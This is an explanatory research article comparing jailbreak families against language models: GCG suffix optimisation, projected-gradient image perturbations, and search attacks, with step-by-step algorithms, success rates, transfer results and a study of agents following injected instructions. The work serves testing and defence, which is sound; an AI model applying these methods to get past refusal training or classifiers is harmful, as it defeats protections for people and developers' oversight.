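# Why resistance to one kind of jailbreak does not carry over to others: gradient, perturbation and evolutionary attacks on frontier AI models compared

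## Jailbreaks, attack families and what it means for robustness to transfer

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often asking a chatbot to play a character without rules. Researchers have since automated the process in several ways, which differ in the part of the input they change and in how much of the model the attacker has to see.

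A model can resist one of these methods almost completely and fail against another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, combined 37 attacks in one testing framework and used it to evaluate 20 models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests under the RedQueen attack and 90.5% under X-Teaming. Both attacks use several turns of ordinary text, so resistance can differ widely even between attacks that might be considered the same kind.

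### A model's refusals and the classifiers around it

Refusal training comes after a model has learned to predict text. The developer shows it harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or lets it answer and rewards the answers that follow the company's policy. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples rather than from a list of forbidden requests, and the developer has to test it to find out how far that tendency extends beyond those examples.

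Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models for "safe completions", an approach that grades the content of an answer instead of training the model to refuse outright. It treats its older model o3 as the refusal-trained baseline. The change matters little for jailbreaks, because OpenAI still trains its models to withhold harmful help and attackers still try to get it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) continues to define jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that circumvent refusal training.

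Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the usual heading for a survey in computer security, short for "systematisation of knowledge"), put the definition formally. Let M be the trained model and P a harmful request that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to the request and sends the result, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

where the judge is the person or model that decides whether the reply fulfils the harmful purpose of P. The judge compares the reply with the original request and does not see T(P), since the transformation may have disguised the request past recognition. A reply that avoids refusing but contains nothing harmful fails this test.

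Refusals come from the model itself, but many commercial systems also add a layer of classifiers. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. It sells the same underlying model, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved customers under the name Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version still routes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

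Classifiers differ in what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older Anthropic design in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the reply. Attackers got past it by having the model give coded replies that looked harmless without the prompt. The replacement reads the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated, and a further classifier reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. OpenAI also added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

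A classifier can err by blocking harmless requests or by missing harmful ones, and the developer chooses the balance. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later narrowed the filter, cutting biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Anyone who tried biology jailbreaks on the public product at launch would have run into the broader filter, regardless of what the underlying model had learned.

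A success rate therefore means little unless we know which layer the attacker faced. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems that guarded different Claude models. They judged the difference in models harmless because, they argued, a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. OpenAI, by contrast, runs the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model with the production classifiers switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers. It reports under trained refusals that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

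### Three families of attack

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. White-box attackers can see the model's weights and its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. Black-box attackers see only the model's replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds a level in between, at which the attacker also receives the scores the model assigns to possible next words. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) calls this level grey-box. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to the leading commercial models, but they can still prepare an attack on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target.

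A gradient attack uses the model's derivatives to choose changes to the input text. Typically the attacker chooses the opening words of a compliant answer, then alters the prompt step by step to make those words more probable. The result is often a string of characters that no person would write. The method needs white-box access to the target or a surrogate. Because text comes in discrete units, a derivative is only a rough guide to the effect of swapping one word for another, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

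Perturbation attacks work on models that accept images or audio as well as text. Pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker with access to the model's gradients can add optimised noise while keeping every value within a small fixed distance of the original. Although this attack uses gradients, it is classed as a perturbation attack because it changes the image or audio rather than the text. Other perturbation attacks apply a transformation, such as distorting the picture or the voice, that still lets people read or hear the content. These attacks need only black-box access.

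In a search attack, the attacker generates whole prompts, sends them to the target, scores the replies and rewrites the more promising prompts for another round. A second language model usually does the rewriting. The search is evolutionary when it keeps a population of prompts and applies mutation and selection to them, as in the genetic algorithm that Nasr and colleagues ran, where a language model produced the mutations. The attacker needs only black-box access but may need many queries. Many familiar jailbreaks belong to none of the three families. Fixed role-play templates, requests in cipher and translations into rarely spoken languages can work without gradients, altered media or search.

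Attacks in any of these families can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive one changes in response to the target or its defence. A search attack is adaptive while it is finding prompts, but sending those same prompts unchanged to a new model is a static attack.

A defence can withstand static attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. One defence marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Across 12 defences, some of them against jailbreaks, their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time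 in most cases, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers used whichever attack seemed most likely to break each defence, so the figures are weak evidence about which attack family is strongest.

OpenAI runs both static and adaptive tests on GPT-6 Astra. The static test uses a fixed set of prompts from attacker models, half of them from an attacker that supplied no training data. In the adaptive test, attackers probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers.

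### Attack transfer and robustness transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two easily confused things. Attack transfer means that an attack input made for one model also works on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates direct attacks, which the attacker constructs on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which the attacker constructs on some other model. Robustness transfer means that a model's resistance to one attack family also holds against another.

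In this invented example, an attacker prepares three attacks on model A and then sends the same inputs to model B. Each figure is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds.

| Attack, prepared on model A | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (optimised text) | 80% | 3% |
| Perturbation attack (altered image) | 70% | 65% |
| Search attack (evolved prompts) | 75% | 4% |

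Each row shows whether an attack transfers from A to B. The altered images work nearly as well on B as on A, while the optimised text and the evolved prompts almost stop working. The column for B shows whether its robustness to one attack extends to the others. B resists both the optimised text and the evolved prompts, so its robustness carries over from gradient attacks to search attacks, even though neither attack transferred from A. That robustness does not extend to the altered images, the one attack that did transfer.

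The table makes B look too robust, however, because a search that started afresh on B might do far better than 4%. A proper test of robustness transfer would let every attacker prepare on the model under test. Gradient attackers can't do this with a closed commercial model because outsiders have no access to its gradients. They must use a surrogate, so a rate of 3% may mean that the model is resistant or that the text failed to carry over from the surrogate.

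### How to count successes

Suppose a test uses n harmful requests. For request i, let yᵢ be 1 if the judge decides that the attack succeeded and 0 if not. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because this is a fraction of the attacker's goals, not attempts. A tester may allow one attempt per request or hundreds, and may record a success if any of them works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1% and K = 392, a number of attempts from one published experiment, this probability is 98%. Some testers instead report the share of individual attempts that succeed, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states whether it is per goal or per attempt. The choice of judge also affects the result.

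A model can also give few harmful answers because it fails to understand the requests, rather than because it resists the attack. Hong and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to several models, first in plain form and then rewritten by various attacks. The small open model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but, averaged over 16 attacks, to only 24.8% of the rewritten ones. In some cases it failed to parse the disguised request, which a more capable model might have decoded and answered.

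Results from several attacks can be summarized by an average or a worst-case success rate. The average measures how well the attacks do overall, but it depends on which attacks are included. Adding ten weak ones would lower it even if the model stayed the same. The worst-case success rate is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeds. It measures what an attacker could achieve by trying every attack, and adding attacks can never lower it. OpenAI applies the same logic to repeated attempts in its adaptive tests, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

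If k attacks have success rates ASR₁ to ASRₖ on the same set of requests, the worst-case rate W obeys

max(ASR₁, …, ASRₖ) ≤ W ≤ min(1, ASR₁ + … + ASRₖ).

W is at least the strongest attack's success rate because it counts every request on which that attack succeeds. It is at most the sum of the separate rates because at least one attack succeeds on each request counted in W, so the sum counts that request at least once. W equals the lower bound when the weaker attacks succeed only on requests where the strongest one also succeeds, and it equals the sum when no two attacks succeed on the same request.

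Hong and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 show how much the summaries can differ. The average success rate over 16 black-box attacks was 4.7%, and most of the static ones scored close to zero. GPTFuzzer, a search attack that mutates prompt templates, reached 41.8%, which the average alone would not reveal. The survey labels that figure the worst case, but it is only the largest single rate. W is at least that high and could be as high as 16 times the average, about 75%.

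The overlap between attacks determines where the true value falls in such a range, and one experiment in the survey measured that overlap. Hong and colleagues ran an attack called ABJAttack on the open model Qwen3-8B four times, each time with a different helper model writing part of the prompt. The four versions succeeded on 61%, 44%, 42% and 27% of requests, an average of 43.5%. The bounds put W between 61% and 100%, and the measured value was 88%. Changing only the helper model let the attack succeed on requests that the other versions had missed: of the 100 requests, 11 were broken only by the strongest version, and another 20 by just one of the weaker three.

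Researchers have offered three explanations for why resistance to one family of jailbreaks often fails against another. The first is that safety training teaches a model to recognise the particular attacks in its training data, which leaves it poorly prepared for families missing from that data. The second is that all jailbreaks exploit one shared weakness, and a defence against a single family blocks one way of exploiting that weakness without removing it. The third is that much of the gap comes from the tests, because attackers in different families put in different amounts of effort, have different access to the model and are scored by different judges.

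## Attacks that follow the model's gradients

Most gradient attacks on language models derive from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a model reads). The algorithm then changes the suffix one token at a time.

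### How GCG finds a suffix

Let x be the whole prompt, of which the attacker may change only the suffix. The attacker also fixes a target y₁, …, y_H, the tokens of an opening that agrees to help. A language model gives a probability for each next token, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of H such numbers. GCG tries to minimise its negative logarithm, the loss:

L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})].

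A loss of 0.7 means that the model opens this way about half the time, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The target opening agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues added the restatement because a suffix could otherwise get the model to say only "sure" by replacing the request with a harmless one.

At each step the attacker wants to know which single change of token would lower the loss most. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible changes, too many to try. The gradient narrows them down. Inside the model each token is a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at that token's place. Real text only ever produces zeros and ones, but the model's arithmetic also works for values in between, so the attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to every entry. Write gᵢ(v) for the derivative at position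 i and vocabulary entry v. Replacing the current token a with v switches one entry off and another on, which gives the estimate

change in L ≈ gᵢ(v) − gᵢ(a).

The term gᵢ(a) is the same for every replacement at position i, so the most promising tokens there are those with the most negative gᵢ(v). One backward pass through the model gives the estimates for all 640,000 changes.

With the settings of the 2023 paper, each step then runs as follows:

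1. For each of the 20 positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives, which makes 5,120 possible changes.
2. It draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlist, each differing from the current suffix in one token.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the true loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there. This choice is the "greedy" part.

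Over 500 steps, this comes to 500 × 512 = 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 gradient computations for one 20-token suffix. The attacker can also look for a universal suffix that works on many requests by adding up their losses. With 25 requests, each step takes 25 × 512 = 12,800 evaluations.

Almost none of GCG's components were new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, used the same gradients but picked one position in advance at each step, whereas GCG compares candidates from all positions. GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact harmful string for 57% of the strings tested, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

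### The results of 2023

Suffixes tailored to single requests succeeded on 99% of 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had stronger safety training. A universal suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests did better on Llama 2, where it worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

The attack's transfer to other models drew the most attention. The researchers developed a few suffixes on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, then added them unchanged to 388 requests to commercial chatbots. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. With no attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs and therefore resembled them. These chatbots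 are several generations old, so their rates don't show how vulnerable current ones are. But the results made GCG the standard gradient attack, and many later claims of robustness are based on tests against it.

### Why gradients are a poor guide in text

Swapping a token changes an entry from 0 to 1, but the estimate above uses a local slope, which is only reliable for small changes. GCG therefore has to check its candidates by running the model.

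The loss surface is also rough, so a search that always takes the best next step can end up in a poor region. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Breadth Beats Depth* how much this weakens the attack. Ordinary GCG used all 500 steps in a single run and succeeded on 43.7% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their version divided the same 500 steps into ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each. It also chose suffixes partly by their results on the hardest requests, not just by average loss. The success rate rose to 78.7% on the same model, so more than half of the model's apparent resistance to GCG came from the weakness of the search.

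The gradient may not contribute much to GCG's success. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, by Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token swaps. With 20-token suffixes and 250,000 evaluations for each method, random swaps succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 and GCG on 45%, a difference well within the margin of error. The random method still needs the model's scores for possible next tokens, so it doesn't work through an ordinary chat window. But if it does as well as GCG, most of GCG's success on this model comes from testing 250,000 candidates and keeping the best.

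### An agreeing opening is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer

GCG measures only how likely the model is to start by agreeing, not whether it goes on to give harmful help. In 2023 that was a reasonable shortcut. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, explains that models of the time could not correct course partway through a reply. Safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that got past them continued much as it would have without that training.

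Newer models often agree to a harmful request but then don't give a useful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labelled the replies by hand. The attack failed about 90% of the time on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 hardly ever refused but gave incomplete or off-topic replies, such as a sarcastic answer about gardening to a question about planting a bomb. Suffixes with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more of these incomplete or off-topic replies, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when the researchers wrote the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, most of the answers were still useless to an attacker.

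A model can look robust for this reason alone. Zhu and colleagues kept GCG and changed only the target, choosing openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers. This raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed opening in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their attack samples several replies from the model, has a judge score how harmful they are, and adjusts the suffix to raise the score. They tested it on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual target and 50% with the new objective.

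### Model size and the choice of judge

Testers can also confuse agreeing with helping when they score the replies. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, by Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), scored GCG in two ways. The first, prefix matching, counts a success whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, so it measures the non-refusal rate. In the second, GPT-4o read the reply and decided whether it was harmful. The researchers used a standard set of harmful requests and a second set about writing harmful code, and averaged the share of successes over ten runs.

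| Model | Harmful requests, prefix matching | Harmful requests, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

About a third of the successes on the two small models disappear under the stricter judge. Prefix matching did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers and rarely uses the stock phrases. A variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape dead ends raised the prefix-matching rate on Llama-3.2-1B to 73.6% but barely changed the GPT-4o rate.

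Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that these models' loss surfaces are harder to search. I would be more cautious, because the conclusion rests on three models from three companies, and the models differ in training as well as size.

The search was also small, with 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100 candidates), about 8% of the number used in 2023. Vicuna-7B is fourteen times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet GCG broke it on nearly every request in 2023, though with more evaluations and a different scoring method. The 4% for GPT-OSS-20B shows that a small GCG run does little against that model, but not whether the model's size is the reason.

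### GCG against a search attack on the same tasks

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with a search attack in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The target was an agent, a model that uses tools such as email on a user's behalf. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's hidden instruction, which software checked by inspecting the simulated environment. The study covered 80 task pairs, combining five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

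GCG optimised 15 tokens on either side of the hidden instruction over 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. TAP, the other attack, is a tree search in which one language model writes and revises the injections and another scores them. Each attack had a version tailored to a single task and a universal version. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
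|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| Tree search, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Tree search, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Tree search did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B without seeing the model's weights. The GPT-5 comparison is less even, because tree search could query GPT-5 and adapt to it, while the GCG injections came from open models and went to GPT-5 unchanged. A rate of about 5% per attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker, since universal tree search succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

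In a further experiment, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones in two of the settings. The success rate was about 33%, against about 25% with gradients, which agrees with Nurlanov and colleagues' result on jailbreaks. Hofer and colleagues also replaced GPT-5, which wrote the tree-search injections, with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The success rate of universal tree search on Qwen3-4B then fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below that of universal GCG. So which of the two attacks did better on this target depended on how capable the model writing the tree-search injections was.

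It is unclear how far these results apply to jailbreaks. Many of the hidden instructions were for ordinary actions, such as sending an email, and the agent should have ignored them because they came from the wrong source. Refusal training instead teaches a model to recognise harmful content. The study is therefore better evidence about GCG as a search method than about refusals.

### When a suffix works on other models

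To measure attack transfer, Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 of the task pairs. Universal injections succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B, 29.6% on Qwen3-235B and 22.3% on a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before acting. The attack largely failed outside the Qwen family, with success rates below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size alone can't explain this, because the injections still worked on a Qwen model nearly sixty times larger than the original. However, the researchers prepared their injections on a single model, and using several might have improved transfer.

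Jailbreak suffixes have transferred better in some tests. Xiao and colleagues prepared ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama 2 and recorded success on 5.8% of requests to Gemma-7B, 44.8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 79.0% to Mistral-7B. The last two figures exceed the 43.7% on Llama 2 itself, so a suffix can succeed more often on a weakly defended model than on the one it was made for. The Gemini figure needs some caution because the main results give no success rate for requests without a suffix, some of which Gemini might have answered anyway. The responses were also judged by a classifier that Zhu and colleagues had found to overcount successes on newer models.

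*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), looks for the cause inside the models. The researchers made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models and measured how each suffix changed the model's activations, especially along the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The further a suffix pushed the activations away from refusal, the more often it worked on requests it was not made for. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one mattered much less. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse, so a failed transfer may depend as much on the model used to make the suffix as on the target.

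How an attacker optimises a suffix also affects how well it transfers. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model they were optimised for, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. Zou and colleagues had already seen transfer decline in 2023 when they ran GCG for too long. In both cases the suffix seems to overfit, exploiting quirks of the surrogate that other models lack. The suffix with the lowest loss on the surrogate may therefore be a poor choice for testing the target.

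### What resistance to gradient attacks shows

When a gradient search fails to find a working suffix, the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Nurlanov and colleagues collected published success rates on one benchmark, where GCG's rate fell from 43.9% on Llama 2 to 9.0% on Llama 3. The rate for PAIR, a search attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt, rose from 9.8% to 24.4%, and the rate for random search inside a long handwritten template rose from 82.0% to 95.0%. The rates come from papers with different budgets, so the exact differences are unreliable, but Llama 3 was clearly not more robust to every attack.

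Llama 3's resistance did not extend even to all gradient attacks, since Zhu and colleagues reached 70% by changing the target opening. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models against the usual agreeing openings, which would fit the view that safety training teaches models to resist particular attacks. The jump also fits the view that weak tests create much of the apparent robustness, and GCG results alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

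Testers have been slow to adopt better attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), who built the *TROPT* toolkit for running and comparing such methods, warn that common benchmarks leave out stronger optimisers and objectives and so risk a false sense of security. AI agents now design improved gradient attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), the best of these had a success rate of up to 80% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard on queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing methods stayed below 50%.

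For an open model, a low GCG success rate is informative only if the attacker tried several targets or scored whole replies, restarted the search many times, and used a strict judge. Passing such a test would still show resistance only to optimised token strings. The usual test for a closed model, which uses transferred suffixes, is even weaker. GPT-5 stopped more than 99% of the transferred GCG injections, but a tree search that wrote readable text got through at least once on nearly a third of the tasks.

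## Attacks that alter images and sound

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. In a common open design, a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the picture and the words together. An attacker who has the weights can differentiate through the whole chain to find how each pixel's brightness affects the reply. A sound recording is also a long list of numbers, so the same approach works on models that accept audio.

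### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to optimise a picture is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it on image classifiers and argued that no attack relying on gradients alone was likely to do much better. To jailbreak a chatbot, the attacker takes the same loss L as in GCG, which is low when the model is likely to open with a compliant answer. Starting from an ordinary picture x₀, each step computes

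xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ))].

The gradient ∇L contains one derivative for every brightness value in the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same small step α towards a lower loss. The limit ε sets how far any value may end up from its starting point, and the projection Π returns any value outside that limit to the nearest permitted one.

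Suppose one pixel value starts at 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each step changes it by 2, and it must stay within 16 of its starting value. If a brighter value would raise the loss, the attack lowers the value to 118, then 116, and reaches 104 after eight steps. A ninth step would give 102, so the projection returns the value to 104.

The limit keeps the picture looking normal, which matters if the attacker has to hide the change from another person. People who jailbreak a chatbot they are using themselves don't have to hide it, so some researchers also test attacks without a limit.

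### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

An attacker can adjust 150,528 values (3 × 224 × 224) in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 20 tokens in the standard GCG suffix. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, compared with 91 digits for the number of possible suffixes with a vocabulary of 32,000. Even if each brightness value can change by at most 16 in either direction, the number of permitted images has about 228,000 digits.

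Smoothness matters as much as size. Pixel values, unlike tokens, can move by amounts small enough for the gradient to be accurate, and they can all move at once. If g₁ to gₙ are the derivatives, the estimated effect of one step is

change in L ≈ −α (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Every term lowers the loss, which helps the attacker. With n = 150,528 and a step of 2, derivatives of only 0.00001 each would together lower the loss by 3, making the target opening about 20 times more likely.

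*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks that tried to make models produce particular toxic phrases. Two text attacks, both older than GCG, could change up to 30 tokens, but neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna. Projected gradient descent on the input image succeeded every time on three vision-language models, two of them built on Vicuna. It took at most 500 steps, each with one gradient computation and none of the candidate testing that GCG requires.

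Vicuna's resistance to text attacks turned out to be weak evidence of its robustness. Carlini and colleagues used brute force on GPT-2, a smaller model, to find inputs that produced a rare output, then ran the text attacks on the same problems. Every problem therefore had a known solution, but the better attack found one only 11% of the time. They conjectured that a stronger text attack would break aligned models too, and GCG soon did. The test Carlini and colleagues used was easier for an attack to pass than a jailbreak test, since any reply that contained the chosen phrase counted as a success.

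Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, came closer to testing jailbreaks. They optimised a single picture to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, then gave it to MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model built on Vicuna, along with 40 harmful instructions. They also optimised a 32-token text, which takes up as much of the model's input as the picture. The table gives the share of replies they judged harmful by hand.

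| Input added to the instruction | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised picture, limit of 16 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The image attack with no limit on alterations outperformed the text attack in every category, although the text attack used about 12 times as much computing. The comparison somewhat favors images because the text attack was AutoPrompt, GCG's weaker predecessor. Qi and colleagues warned that better text methods might narrow the gap.

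### Images that break one model and fail on the next

Image attacks are easy to make, but they worry developers of closed models less because they transfer poorly between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They optimised each image to work on many harmful requests and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. They had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

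Optimising an image on several models at once did not help it transfer to others, although the same approach had helped GCG suffixes. An image optimised on eight models jailbroke all eight but none outside the group, and took no more steps than an attack on one model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Theirs had 786,432 adjustable values, which may be enough to jailbreak eight models without exploiting a weakness that a ninth would share.

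Attacks did transfer between nearly identical models. In one experiment, four models started from identical parts and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image made on the first raised the judge's score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. Further training weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack. An image optimised on eight models closely related to a target worked nearly as well as a direct attack.

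Even then, no image transferred to one closely related model, whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. This suggested that transfer depends a lot on how the projector passes pictures to the language model.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, built a general explanation from that observation. They distinguish attacks on the input, which every model receives in the same form, from attacks on a model's representations, the internal vectors whose arrangement differs from model to model. They expect input attacks to transfer, but representation attacks to transfer only if the two models' representations are arranged similarly.

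They first proved this in a simple case. One model computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w turns that representation into an output. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects their outputs equally. But an attacker who adds the same vector δ to both representations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

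If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first model affects the second in the opposite direction half the time. The average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) times its size on the first model, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in three kinds of real network. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Noise added to the pixels transferred between them, but noise added to their internal layers mostly did not. For language models, they optimised 80 vectors and inserted them directly in front of the request, bypassing the vocabulary. These vectors could jailbreak the model they came from but had almost no effect on independently developed models. In the last test, which used vision-language models without pictures, GCG suffixes optimised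 on two models at a time transferred to some of the other 14, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

On this account, an image attack works more like an attack on representations than an attack on text. No two of the vision-language models the researchers compared had similar vectors for the same pictures after the projector. When the researchers skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack did transfer. Inserted vectors also transferred between 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned from the same starting point. The representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

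This explains why Schaeffer and colleagues saw transfer only between closely related models. The distinction is not strict, though, because pixels are also a shared input, and pixel noise did transfer between the image classifiers. To maintain the distinction, Gupta and colleagues have to treat text as the model's real input and pictures as a disturbance to its internal vectors. That is plausible for models that connect a separate vision encoder to an existing language model, the only kind they tested, but less plausible for models trained on text and images from the start. An attacker who can only upload pictures to a closed model also cannot use the vectors that transferred.

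### Newer image attacks transfer better

If optimised pictures depend on quirks of one model, an attacker can try to reduce that dependence. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that a successful picture could stop working on the open model LLaVA-1.5 after a change of only 0.0002 to the model's weights. Such pictures relied heavily on the model's early layers and, as optimisation went on, on fine detail with little meaning. Their attack penalises both kinds of reliance. On one set of requests, it raised success on another model, LLaVA-1.6, from the ordinary attack's 61% to 69%. Even 61% looks high next to Schaeffer and colleagues' results, but the ordinary attack used an average of 45 queries per request.

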